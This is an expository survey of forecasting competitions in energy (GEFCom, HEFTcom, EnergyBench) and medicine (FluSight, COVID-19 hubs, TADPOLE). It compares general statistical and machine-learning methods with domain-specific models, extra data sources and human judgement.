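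Earlier temperatures also affect demand, because buildings warm and cool slowly, so the third hot day in a row brings more demand than the first. Forecasters call this the recency effect. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014) relied mainly on current and past temperatures and past demand in their entry to a 2012 contest, described in *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*.

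The forecaster also has to decide which weather stations to use. The 2012 contest supplied temperatures from 11 stations for 20 zones, and its organisers did not say which station was near which zone. One solution is to rank the stations by how well each explains a zone's past load, average the readings from the best few, and use held-back data to decide how many to include.

Load also has daily, weekly and yearly cycles that affect each other. Ziel found that New England's winter peaks always came between about 4 and 9 p.m., while summer peaks could come at any time from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. A model that adds a fixed daily pattern to a fixed yearly one cannot reproduce this, so he let the weekly pattern change with the season.

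### The three Global Energy Forecasting Competitions

A working group of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, ran the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions (GEFCom) in 2012, 2014 and 2017. According to the organisers' blog post *Preview Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2014), more than 200 teams submitted over 2,000 entries to the first competition in two months. One track covered wind power. In the other, 105 teams worked with four and a half years of hourly electricity load from a US utility. They had to forecast load and also fill gaps in the record. Filling the gaps was easier than real forecasting because teams could see the load after each gap.

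*GEFCom2012 winners* (2013) lists four winning teams in the load track, and the titles of their papers in R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions* show that they used varied methods. Colin Singleton and Nathaniel Charlton came first with a refined regression equation. James Lloyd came second with gradient boosting and Gaussian processes, which forecast from similar past cases. Ben Taieb and Hyndman, who ranked fifth but won the fourth prize, also used gradient boosting.

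The third-placed team came from the research division of EDF, the French electricity company. Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014) split load into a long-term trend, a part that depends on temperature and the calendar, and a short-term part. For the middle part they used a generalised additive model, which has the form

load = β₀ + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of year) + …

Each f is a smooth curve whose shape the model learns from the data, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that the temperature curve is a parabola.

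The 2014 competition required quantile forecasts in four tracks (load, price, wind and solar) and attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*). In the load track, entrants forecast 99 quantiles for every hour of the following month, twelve times at weekly intervals. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression for GEFCom2014* (Haben and Giasemidis, 2016) describes one of the winning entries.

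Two teams from EDF took the top two places in the load track, both with additive models. Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015) combined additive models with quantile regression and applied the same approach to prices in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*. The other team forecast load with a regression, simulated temperatures, and resampled the regression's past errors to obtain quantiles (*GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*).

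Some entrants used one method for several tracks. Juban, Ohlsson and colleagues (2016) describe their framework as "generic" in *A multiple quantile regression approach to the wind, solar, and price tracks*. It could handle both wind and solar partly because the organisers gave every team in those tracks the same forecasts from the European weather centre, ECMWF.

The 2017 competition was the first of the three to require real-time forecasts, as Hong, Xie and Black (2019) note in *Global energy forecasting competition 2017*. In the qualifying match, teams forecast nine quantiles of hourly load in eight New England zones and two totals, for whole months from January to April. The defined track allowed only past load, past temperatures and the calendar, while the open track allowed any data. Of the 177 teams that registered, 53 completed the defined track and 20 the open one. The best teams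 then forecast load at 161 delivery points of a US utility.

The organisers scored each entry by how far its pinball loss was below that of the Vanilla model, which was also a benchmark in 2014. The Vanilla model is a regression on a trend, the calendar, and the temperature with its square and cube. To get quantiles, the organisers ran it on 99 temperature scenarios, made by shifting 11 years of temperatures by up to four days in either direction.

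### The winner of 2017 and a simple rival

The software company Tangent Works won the defined track. *Automatic Model Building in GEFCom 2017 Qualifying Match* (Dolinský, Starovská and Tóth, 2019) describes its program, which generates a very large number of transformed variables, such as moving averages and products of two variables, and keeps only the most useful ones. The program built a separate model for each zone and hour of the day from the latest three years of data. The team ran these models on 91 temperature scenarios, made from 13 years of records shifted by up to three days. The benchmark simulated temperatures in nearly the same way, so the winner's lead must have come from its load models.

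The table shows the percentage improvement over the benchmark. Ziel's row averages his published results for the ten zones.

| Round and month | 1, Jan | 2, Feb | 3, Feb | 4, Mar | 5, Mar | 6, Apr | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent Works, as submitted | 14.6 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Same models, always with a trend | 14.6 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 12.3 |
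| Same models, never with a trend | −7.2 | −7.1 | −7.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | −17.1 | −3.1 |
| Ziel | 9.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 7.0 |

The trend was a variable equal to 1 in 2003, 2 in 2004 and so on up to 15 in 2017. Tangent Works would still have won with it in every round, but without it the same models, with the same temperatures and holidays, would have done worse than the benchmark and come eleventh. A plot of the yearly totals is enough to show that a trend may be useful, and the team says that in some zones it was "obvious to the naked eye". However, the models without the variable did better in March.

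Ziel's method used much less information about the weather. To estimate the trend, he regressed the logarithm of load on the calendar and temperature over ten years, then averaged the residuals over the preceding 52 weeks. He used temperature only in this step, where it kept him from mistaking a mild winter for a lasting fall in demand. He then removed the trend and fitted quantile regressions to the remainder, with 46 coefficients for the day of the week, the time of year and the interaction between them. He ignored public holidays and the links between the zones, although two of the ten zones were sums of others.

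Ziel came fourth in the defined track and second in the open track. He argues that weather forecasts are too imprecise to help much at the range these contests required. The load history already contains the shape of a typical January. Tangent Works similarly found that its quantiles changed so little with new data that the team could have submitted its forecasts for all of 2017 at the start.

The open track came close to testing how much extra inputs improve forecasts. Its organisers expected more accurate forecasts than in the other track, but only one of the 20 teams that completed it beat a method that used almost none of the extra inputs. The evidence is limited, because fewer teams took part and the strongest may have chosen the other track.

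On average, Ziel's simpler method improved on the benchmark by a little over half as much as the winner's, and nearly a third of that improvement came from Maine, where the benchmark did badly. His method also drew on expertise. He forecasts energy for a living, and he let the weekly pattern vary with the season, which suits electricity, although a plot of the data would suggest it too.

Slawek Smyl, who won M4 the following year, came third in the qualifying match. Smyl and Hua (2019), in *Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting*, used a plain average of the quantiles from gradient-boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, none of which was designed for electricity. He won M4 with a different method, so his skill carried over from energy to the general contest, rather than a particular model.

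### Wind and solar power in 2024

The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition (HEFTcom) tested forecasters on a task where the weather matters much more. Teams forecast the combined output of Hornsea 1, a 1.2-gigawatt wind farm off the English coast, and about 2.4 gigawatts of solar panels in the east of England. Every morning from 19 February to 18 May 2024, they submitted nine quantiles for each half-hour of the next day, along with a bid to sell the power.

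Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, report that 66 teams took part and 24 finished. The table gives the average pinball loss and total revenue of selected entries.

| Entry | Pinball loss (MWh) | Revenue (£ million) | Main forecasting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 88.88 | Gradient-boosted trees, three weather sources |
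| UI BUD | 23.18 | 88.07 | No weather data beyond what the organisers supplied |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 88.29 | Neural networks, own AI weather model |
| GEB | 25.16 | 88.18 | Gradient-boosted trees, two weather sources |
| Organisers' advanced entry | 25.38 | 87.96 | Details withheld |
| Organisers' benchmark | 53.58 | 82.23 | Ignored an outage at the wind farm |

SVK's loss was 59% lower than the benchmark's, but the benchmark was easy to beat because it ignored a cable fault that had cut the wind farm's capacity in January. The organisers' advanced entry is a better comparison, and SVK beat it by 13%.

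The organisers concluded that gradient-boosted trees remain competitive and that results depended heavily on implementation. Most teams, including many that did badly, used trees, combined several models, selected features and tuned settings. The better teams chose features by testing them on held-back data, while lower-ranked ones tended to choose them by exploring the data. A mistake in a single quantile for a single half-hour raised one team's average loss from about 29 MWh to more than 2.6 billion MWh.

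SVK's three members describe their entry in Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026), *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*. Its steps, as Browell and colleagues summarise them, were:

1. Collect weather forecasts from German, American and Norwegian models. The organisers supplied the first two.
2. Turn the forecasts into features by taking the values at each grid point, the values from earlier and later times, and the changes between them, and add the hour and date.
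3. Train separate gradient-boosted trees for each weather source, and for wind and solar, which makes six models that each forecast nine quantiles.
4. Cap the wind forecasts at the capacity that the wind farm's operator had reported as available.
5. For each quantile, fit a linear quantile regression that combines the 27 forecasts from the three weather sources, again separately for wind and solar.
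6. Add the wind and solar quantiles, with an adjustment for the correlation between them.

If one weather source failed to arrive, the team filled the gap with forecasts from the others. The only tree setting it tuned was the number of boosting rounds.

In step 6, a mathematically better method made little difference. If wind and solar errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 100 MWh each, the 90% quantile of each is 128 MWh above its mean. Adding the two gives 256 MWh, but the 90% quantile of the total is only 181 MWh above its mean. Correcting for this brought only a very small benefit in SVK's tests. GEB dealt with the problem more thoroughly by forecasting 101 quantiles for each source, enough to approximate the full distributions, and then computing the distribution of the sum (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting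 and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*).

Extra data helped more. In a test on 2023 data, the Norwegian weather forecasts cut SVK's loss by 8%. If they helped as much in the contest, SVK would have scored about 24.1 without them and lost first place to UI BUD. UI BUD and GEB still reached the top five with only the organisers' data.

Knowing how a power system works gave teams several advantages. Solar capacity in eastern England had grown from 2,609 to 2,741 megawatts by the start of the contest, so models trained on past data forecast too little solar power. GEB corrected its forecasts as new data came in. Teams that forecast wind and solar separately had an advantage during the cable fault, because they could cap the wind forecast alone. Nobody anticipated the 37 hours affected by negative prices, when producers may have to pay to deliver power. On 23 March the wind farm stopped generating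 for seven hours, which no team forecast.

The winners credit their success to separate models for wind and solar, the three weather sources, never missing a submission, and the way they handled the cable fault. They do not list a new algorithm among the reasons.

### Accuracy and revenue

The trading track makes it possible to put a price on accuracy. In each half-hour, a team sold x megawatt-hours in the day-ahead auction at a price D, and its plants then produced y. The market settled the difference at the imbalance price S, which the organisers adjusted for the team's own effect on the market:

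revenue = xD + (y − x)(S − 0.07(y − x))

Suppose the plants produce 500 MWh, the auction price is £60 and the imbalance price is £53. A team that bids exactly 500 earns £30,000. A team that bids 550 earns £33,000 in the auction and buys back the missing 50 MWh at £56.50 each, for a total of £30,175. The best bid is

x = y − (S − D)/0.14

which here is 550. None of the three quantities on the right is known at the time of the auction, so a team needs a view on prices as well as on the wind.

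Among the better HEFTcom teams, a pinball loss 1 MWh lower was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months. In M6, there was almost no such link between forecasting and investment performance. One likely reason is that HEFTcom's teams sold the quantity they were forecasting, while M6's teams had to pick investments.

Forecasting rank was still only loosely linked to trading rank. Ihubex, a student team, ranked twelfth in forecasting and seventh in trading, while LSEG Power Team ranked sixth and thirteenth. SVK, Ihubex and GEB each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their median forecast, which Browell and colleagues equate to a forecast improvement of more than 10%. Bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, about £3 million more than the winner earned. Perfect bids, which also require knowing the prices, would have earned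 £105.2 million.

Rnt came second in trading although it mostly bid its median forecast. Errors in forecasting Britain's wind affect the imbalance price, so a team that makes the same mistakes as everyone else tends to run short when power is expensive. Rnt's unusual weather model probably made its errors less like the market's, an advantage that ordinary accuracy scores don't measure.

### The same methods with and without weather forecasts

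HEFTcom's entries differed in both method and data, so a cleaner test is to run one method twice, with and without weather data. Two live energy benchmarks opened in 2026, but only one allows this comparison.

Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Arena*, describe a permanent contest in which anyone can submit forecasts before the European day-ahead auction closes at noon. They built it partly because the results of fixed contests become outdated, since a method that did best on prices from 2011 to 2018 may not suit a market with far more wind and solar power. Entrants may use any data, including private data, and need not say what they used, so the leaderboard can show who forecasts best but not whether their method or their data explains it.

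Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026) run all the methods themselves in *EnergyBench*. Every method forecasts the next day's price, wind power, solar power and load for each quarter-hour from one set of data, frozen at 11:30 each morning. The benchmark covers Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany with Luxembourg, and the two halves of Denmark. The outside inputs include forecasts from three weather models and, for prices, a load forecast and fuel costs.

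The table shows results from the first 32 days, starting on 2 October 2026. Each figure is the method's error divided by the error of a naive forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier. Ridge regression is linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. All four entries used two years of training data.

| Method | Price | Wind | Solar | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, past values only | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
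| Ridge regression, with outside inputs | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 1.51 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, past values only | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, with outside inputs | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Outside inputs cut the error on wind by 63% for ridge regression and 75% for the trees. When both methods had the inputs, the trees' error was 22% lower than ridge regression's, so the choice between them mattered much less. Genov and colleagues ran ten pretrained models with and without the inputs, and the errors were 37% to 51% lower with them.

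On 8 October, for example, wind output on the Belgian grid stayed above 3 gigawatts until midday and fell to about 1.1 by evening. A pretrained model given only past output forecast less than 0.3 gigawatts throughout the day. When it was also given weather forecasts, its forecast followed the actual output, although it placed the evening decline too late.

For load, by contrast, outside inputs nearly doubled ridge regression's error, perhaps because a straight line cannot follow demand that rises in both cold and hot weather. The trees can represent such a curve, and their error fell by 23%. The error of most pretrained models changed little, since recent weeks already contain the daily and weekly cycles. October is also mild, and the weather may matter more for load in January or July.

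The inputs also changed the ranking of the methods. With past values only, ridge regression beat the trees on price, wind and load, and the two were almost level on solar. With outside inputs, the trees won on all four. The comparison is imperfect because the trees with inputs joined two weeks after the start and so forecast different days. Still, it suggests that the winner of a contest without explanatory variables, such as M4, can be the wrong method for a company that has them.

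Kleinebrahm and colleagues point to research on day-ahead prices that used official wind and solar forecasts as inputs. These forecasts come out after 18:00, six hours after the auction closes, so no bidder could have used them.

On wind and solar in Belgium and the Netherlands, the trees with outside inputs had 1% more error than the forecasts that grid operators publish before the auction, a gap too small to matter. On load in four zones, their error was 22% higher than the operators'. The operators may have better methods or better data about their own networks, and the results do not show which.

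### Whether any method belongs to energy

Most of the leading methods in these contests are general ones. Retailers use gradient-boosted trees, quantile regression is a standard statistical tool, and averaging forecasts works almost everywhere. *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* (Browell, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) describes a second-place entry that combined a tree model with an additive model and beat either model alone.

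Some methods that did well in the M competitions did not transfer. Genov and colleagues initially included ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, but dropped them after two weeks because they were not competitive. They attribute this to the form of the data, which was 28 days of quarter-hourly values with a daily cycle of 96 steps. These methods do well on series recorded at longer intervals, which made up most of M4. The ranking of methods therefore differed between a general contest and an industry one, but the recording interval explains the difference at least as well as the industry does.

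Additive models are the best candidate for a method specialised for energy. They came third in the load track in 2012 and took the top two places in 2014. After the pandemic lockdowns disrupted the usual demand patterns, De Vilmarest and Goude won another contest with a combination of methods, of which additive models had the lowest errors. The luck described earlier rarely produces such a run. Additive models also suit the problem because they can learn the curve that links load to temperature and let the forecaster inspect it.

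But Yannig Goude of EDF was on a winning team in 2012, in 2014 and after the lockdowns, and the runner-up in 2014 also came from EDF. The run of wins may reflect the experience of one company's forecasters more than the merits of additive models, which any statistician can fit to any kind of data. EnergyBench could help separate these explanations because it tests submitted code on identical inputs, but none of its 43 entries at the end of October 2026 was an additive model.

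## Medicine and pharmaceuticals: whether subject knowledge improves forecasts

Energy forecasters mostly adapted general methods. Epidemiologists have their own type of model, based on how infections pass from person to person, so an epidemic forecasting competition is a better place to look for a method specific to one field.

The M6 organisers suggested contests in medicine and pharmaceuticals, but medical contests already existed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Before that, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, flu modellers published most of their results months or years late and used different targets and scores, so nobody could compare their models during a season.

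| Contest | Period | What entrants forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FluSight | Every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21 | Flu-like illness at first, hospital admissions since 2021–22 |
| Similar US challenges | Various years, 2015 to 2023 | Dengue, *Aedes* mosquitoes, West Nile virus |
| US COVID-19 Forecast Hub | From April 2020 | Cases, hospital admissions and deaths |
| European COVID-19 Forecast Hub | From March 2021 | Cases and deaths in 32 countries |
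| RespiCast, a European hub | From 2023 | Flu-like illness and respiratory infections in 26 countries |
| TADPOLE | Results in 2020 | The progress of Alzheimer's disease in individual patients |
| USAID contest | 2020 | Contraceptive use in Côte d'Ivoire |

By May 2022 the US hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

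### How a model of disease spread works

A statistical model relies only on patterns in past data. A mechanistic model uses knowledge of how a disease spreads. The simplest kind divides people into those who can still catch the disease (the susceptible), those who have it and those who have recovered and are immune. If I people are infected this week, S of the N people in a town are susceptible, and each case would infect R others if everyone were susceptible, then

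new infections next week = R × I × S/N

The table shows two imaginary epidemics, each in a town of 10,000 people and starting with 100 cases that last a week. In town A, nobody is immune at the start and R is 2. In town B, half the people are immune and R is 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New infections, town A | 198 | 384 | 716 | 1,232 | 1,816 | 2,017 | 1,427 |
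| New infections, town B | 196 | 369 | 640 | 946 | 1,040 | 711 | 284 |

Infections in town A grew by 47% in week 5. A forecaster who extends that growth rate expects 2,677 infections in week 6 and 3,946 in week 7. The mechanistic model forecasts the peak and the fall because it tracks how few people are left to infect.

But it can only do this if the forecaster knows R and the number of susceptible people. The two towns look almost the same in weeks 1 and 2, although town A's epidemic peaks twice as high. People also change their behaviour during an epidemic. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* attributes the limits of epidemic forecasting mainly to these social and political dynamics, which matter more in outbreaks of new diseases than in seasonal ones.

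### Mechanistic and statistical models in FluSight

Every week in the flu season, FluSight teams forecast each state's hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead as 23 quantiles. CDC scores the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is twice the average pinball loss over the quantiles, and compares them with a baseline. The baseline is the naive forecast, with a range based on past weekly changes. A relative score of 0.8 means an error about 20% smaller than the baseline's.

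The table shows selected results from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024). The "ensemble" is CDC's combined forecast, the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile.

| Entry | Type | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic | 1.02 | 0.61 |
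| FluSight ensemble | Combination | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| UMass-trends | Combination of simple trend forecasts | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SigSci-CREG | Statistical | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| JHU-CovidSP | Mechanistic | – | 1.88 |

Both types of model ranked near the top and near the bottom. CMU-TimeSeries, from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only entry to beat the ensemble in both seasons. It was a basic autoregression, which forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values. A mechanistic model, MOBS-GLEAM, had the best score in either season, but it had been slightly worse than the baseline a year earlier. Mathis and colleagues could not identify any model feature reliably associated with accuracy.

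The baseline was hard to beat, especially in 2021–22, when flu came in two waves and lasted into June. Only 5 of the 21 teams' models beat it that season, compared with 11 of 16 in 2022–23. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the baseline beat nine of that season's 28 models.

Two seasons are too few to compare types of model, but Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that no type was consistently the best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models up to 2019–20, when teams forecast flu-like illness. In the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference.

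They also found that teams with more years in the contest tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may learn from taking part, although the same pattern would appear if weak teams dropped out. Skill clearly differs between teams. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, one team had the best overall score in all four seasons from 2014–15 to 2017–18. If ten equally good teams had entered each year, the first winner would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the next three seasons too. The people may matter more than the type of model, as with EDF's forecasters in the energy contests.

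The European COVID-19 hub gave similar results. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* analysed 181,851 predictions from 47 models. The raw scores differed between model types, but most of the difference disappeared after adjustment for country, stage of the epidemic and forecast horizon. Without this adjustment, a model type that teams used mostly in calm periods would look better than it was. Models for a single country or region did slightly better than models for several, which is weak evidence for specialising by place.

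### Whether mechanistic models gain at longer horizons

In town A, the simple extrapolation was 33% too high one week ahead and 177% too high two weeks ahead. Knowledge of how diseases spread should therefore improve forecasts more at longer horizons.

*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) tested 14 models on 324 simulated outbreaks. Mechanistic models improved relative to statistical ones when the horizon increased from 7 to 14 days. But the outbreaks came from Covasim, itself a model of disease spread, so the test may have favoured models with similar assumptions. Even on these data, every model was the best on some forecasts and the worst on others, according to the journal version.

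FluSight's real data do not clearly show the same gain. A 95% prediction interval, which runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile, should contain the true figure 95% of the time. In 2022–23, intervals from the mechanistic model PSI-DICE contained it 88% of the time one week ahead and 75% four weeks ahead. For the statistical model CMU-TimeSeries, the figures were 86% and 87%. These results cover only two entries and measure how well the intervals reflected uncertainty, not overall accuracy, so they cannot settle whether subject knowledge improves forecasts. But they suggest that an assumption about how an epidemic will turn can make forecasts too confident.

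### How the combined forecast ranked

The FluSight ensemble came second in 2021–22, fifth in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24, and Hines and colleagues found it among the leading forecasts every year. It was also the most consistent across places. In 2022–23 it did at least as well as the baseline in all 52 jurisdictions (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico), and no single model did. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports consistently strong performance by the European hub's ensemble.

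The ensemble failed when flu changed quickly. In late November 2022, as admissions rose steeply, its 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the actual number of admissions in only 29% of jurisdictions. In the worst week for forecasts four weeks ahead, the intervals contained the actual number in 15%. Hospitals most need forecasts in weeks like these. Averaging models cannot help much if nearly all of them predict a slower rise.

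CDC might improve its forecasts by giving more weight to models that have recently been accurate. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared six such weightings with the plain median over three seasons. The best weighting cut the error on state forecasts by 13% in 2022–23, 6% in 2023–24 and 4% in 2024–25, but nobody could have known in advance which weighting would be best. A median with weights based on the previous six weeks was more accurate than the plain median in the first two seasons and less accurate in the third. On national totals in 2022–23, the three weighted means had more than twice the plain median's error. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median until one weighting is consistently better.

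The plain median's error on state forecasts was about a quarter lower than the baseline's in the first two seasons and 40% lower in the third. Most of the gain therefore came from combining many teams' forecasts rather than from knowing which team to trust.

### How a retail method won the 2023–24 season

Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the software company JMP, was the only model to beat the ensemble in 2023–24. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Flusion*) modelled it closely on the winning solution to the part of M5 on quantile forecasts of Walmart's sales. One of them, Russell Wolfinger, had co-written that solution.

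Flusion had little training data. Hospitals began reporting flu admissions to the national system in 2020, and the pandemic made the first two years unusual, so only one normal season was available. Ray and colleagues added two older data sources. One was a network of selected hospitals that report flu patients. The other was an estimate of the share of doctor visits due to flu, which they calculated by multiplying the share of patients with flu-like symptoms by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for flu.

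Their main model worked as follows:

1. Put all three sources on a similar scale. This included taking the fourth root of each figure, which turns a sixteenfold rise into a doubling.
2. Compute 114 features, such as the recent level, slope and curvature of the series, the week of the season, the number of weeks before or after Christmas, and the state's population.
3. Train gradient-boosted trees on all sources and places at once to forecast each quantile of the change since the last report.
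4. Repeat this 100 times, each time with a random 70% of the seasons, and take the median.

Flusion averaged the result with a second tree model and an autoregression. In the final scores, its relative error was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for the FluSight ensemble.

Ray and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives each version's relative score on the same season.

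| Version | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Flusion, all three models | 0.622 |
| Main tree model alone | 0.625 |
| Main tree model without the corrections for reporting | 0.600 |
| Separate tree model for each state | 0.780 |
| Main tree model with national hospital reports only | 0.857 |
| Autoregression alone | 0.815 |

The extra data made the largest difference. Without the two older sources, the tree model's error was 37% higher, which would have made it less accurate than the ensemble. Training a separate model for each state raised the error by 25%, so a single global model did better, as in M4.

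This required knowledge of flu. Someone had to know that the older sources existed and measured nearly the same thing, and that the pandemic seasons would mislead the model. The Christmas feature, which reflects the usual flu peak around the holiday, was among the five that the trees used most often.

Corrections based on expert knowledge also made the forecasts worse. The hospital network misses more cases in years with less testing, so the team scaled up its figures season by season. They also multiplied the symptom data by the test results for a similar reason. Without these corrections, the error was 4% lower.

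This evidence comes from one season, and rankings in FluSight can change quickly. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which adapts a method for filling in missing parts of images. Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25 by average error in hospital admissions. Its designers attribute the change to improvements in the algorithm. But it ranked only 11th in 2024–25 by the relative score, which compares models on the same forecasts.

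### Newer data and corrected data

The Carnegie Mellon team's results from 2024–25 also suggest that data matter. That flu season was the worst in 15 years and very different from the two before it. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) tried three outside sources: emergency department visits, Google searches for symptoms and measurements of virus in wastewater. The emergency visits improved their forecasts the most. Training the model only on weeks around the same time of year, a simple way to account for flu being seasonal, also helped.

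The same assumption made their COVID-19 forecasts less accurate. The team's forecast at the start of the season was partly based on past winters, and it greatly overestimated admissions in states that had no winter wave. Relying on subject knowledge can lead to errors when a disease does not behave as expected.

Late corrections to the data were another problem, because hospitals' first reports are incomplete and some states later revise them heavily. When Shemetov and Weber reran their best model as if the corrected figures had been available from the start, it generally beat every other model by a good margin. Faster or more complete reporting might therefore improve FluSight's forecasts more than a new forecasting method would.

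### People against models

Experts can use information that is not in any data set, such as news of a poor vaccine match. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier studies that compared human forecasts with models, one on flu in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. People tended to do better than the models on cases but did worse than the combination of models on COVID-19 deaths. The results were the same when the researchers counted only the forecasts of self-declared experts.

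Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so case counts give a model most of the information it needs to forecast deaths. Cases depend more on what people and governments are about to do, which a person can learn from the news.

Human forecasters may also be more cautious when an epidemic is growing quickly. From October 2022 to January 2023, only one FluSight entry had 95% intervals that contained the true figure more than 80% of the time, and it was based on human judgement. It submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation.

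*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared experts' forecasts of Pennsylvania's 2024–25 flu season with a model's. One forecast was the share of cases from the H3 strain, which turned out to be 40%. The experts gave the true value a probability of 0.25, and the model gave it 0.06. In explaining their forecasts, the experts cited falling vaccination rates, a poor match between vaccine and virus, and bird flu. One of them had also run a mathematical model on the spot, so the experts' forecasts were not purely human judgement. Their range was much narrower than the model's, which is an advantage only when the range contains the true value. One forecast for one state is too little evidence to judge whether it usually would.

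CDC published an outlook for the following season in August 2025. Its later *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak fell within the expected range but that the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had predicted.

Betting markets combine the judgements of many people who have money at stake. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, converted prices on Polymarket, a betting site, into forecasts. In 16 weekly markets on flu hospitalisations between January and May 2026, these forecasts did worse than the FluSight ensemble and most individual FluSight models. In the best mixture of market and ensemble forecasts, the market received no weight under two of the three scores used and brought a negligible gain under the third. For measles, an ARIMA model that used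 only past case counts beat the market in every month from January to April.

The traders made some elementary mistakes. A running total of hospitalisations cannot fall, but in the first flu market, traders put 7.8% of the probability on totals lower than the one already published. This share shrank later in the season but never reached zero. Trading typically came to between $15,000 and $25,000 a week, so traders had little to gain from correcting the prices.

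Dudley and Magdaleno say that their method favours the markets, because late prices reflect news that the models did not have. However, they averaged the scores over the whole time each market was open, including the early period when little was known. More importantly, most traders are not epidemiologists, so the result is evidence about small betting markets rather than about experts.

### Forecasting the course of Alzheimer's disease

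Models of how a disease develops inside a patient are a different kind of subject knowledge. The TADPOLE challenge tested them on people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, using a long-running American study that gives volunteers regular brain scans and memory tests. Entrants trained their models on past records and forecast the same people's future. Like M6, the contest was live, so nobody could tune a model to the outcomes. *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (2020) compared 92 algorithms from 33 teams after 18 months.

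Teams forecast three things for each person: the diagnosis (healthy, mildly impaired or demented), the score on a set of memory and thinking tests called ADAS-Cog 13, and the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain that grow as the surrounding tissue shrinks.

*TADPOLE Challenge* (2020) reports that the winner on diagnosis used gradient boosting and scored 0.931 on a measure of how well a forecast separates the diagnoses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The winner on ventricle volume combined a spline regression, which fits a smooth curve, with a disease progression model, which estimates how far each patient's disease has advanced. Its average error was 0.41% of the volume inside the skull, or about 6 millilitres if that volume is 1.5 litres.

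On the memory and thinking tests, no entry was much better than a benchmark the organisers gave entrants beforehand. The benchmark was a mixed-effects model, which fits an average trend and lets each patient differ from it. One possible reason is that test scores vary with a person's mood, sleep and familiarity with the test. If the chance variation in a person's score has a standard deviation of 4 points, even a perfect forecast of their underlying condition would miss by about 3.2 points on average.

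Knowledge of the disease may have helped forecast the ventricles, which change slowly and in one direction, while a general method forecast diagnosis best. The contest does not show how much of the ventricle result came from the progression model, because the winner also used spline regression, a general method. Separating their effects would require a comparison like Ray and colleagues'.

### Contraceptives in Côte d'Ivoire

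There appears to be no large public contest in forecasting medicine sales. The nearest equivalent is the Intelligent Forecasting Competition that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) held in 2020. Entrants forecast three months of contraceptive use at public health sites in Côte d'Ivoire. *Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management* (2023), an account by one of the teams, describes a task covering 151 sites and 10 products, or more than 1,000 monthly series. After cleaning, the team had 762 series of 42 months each.

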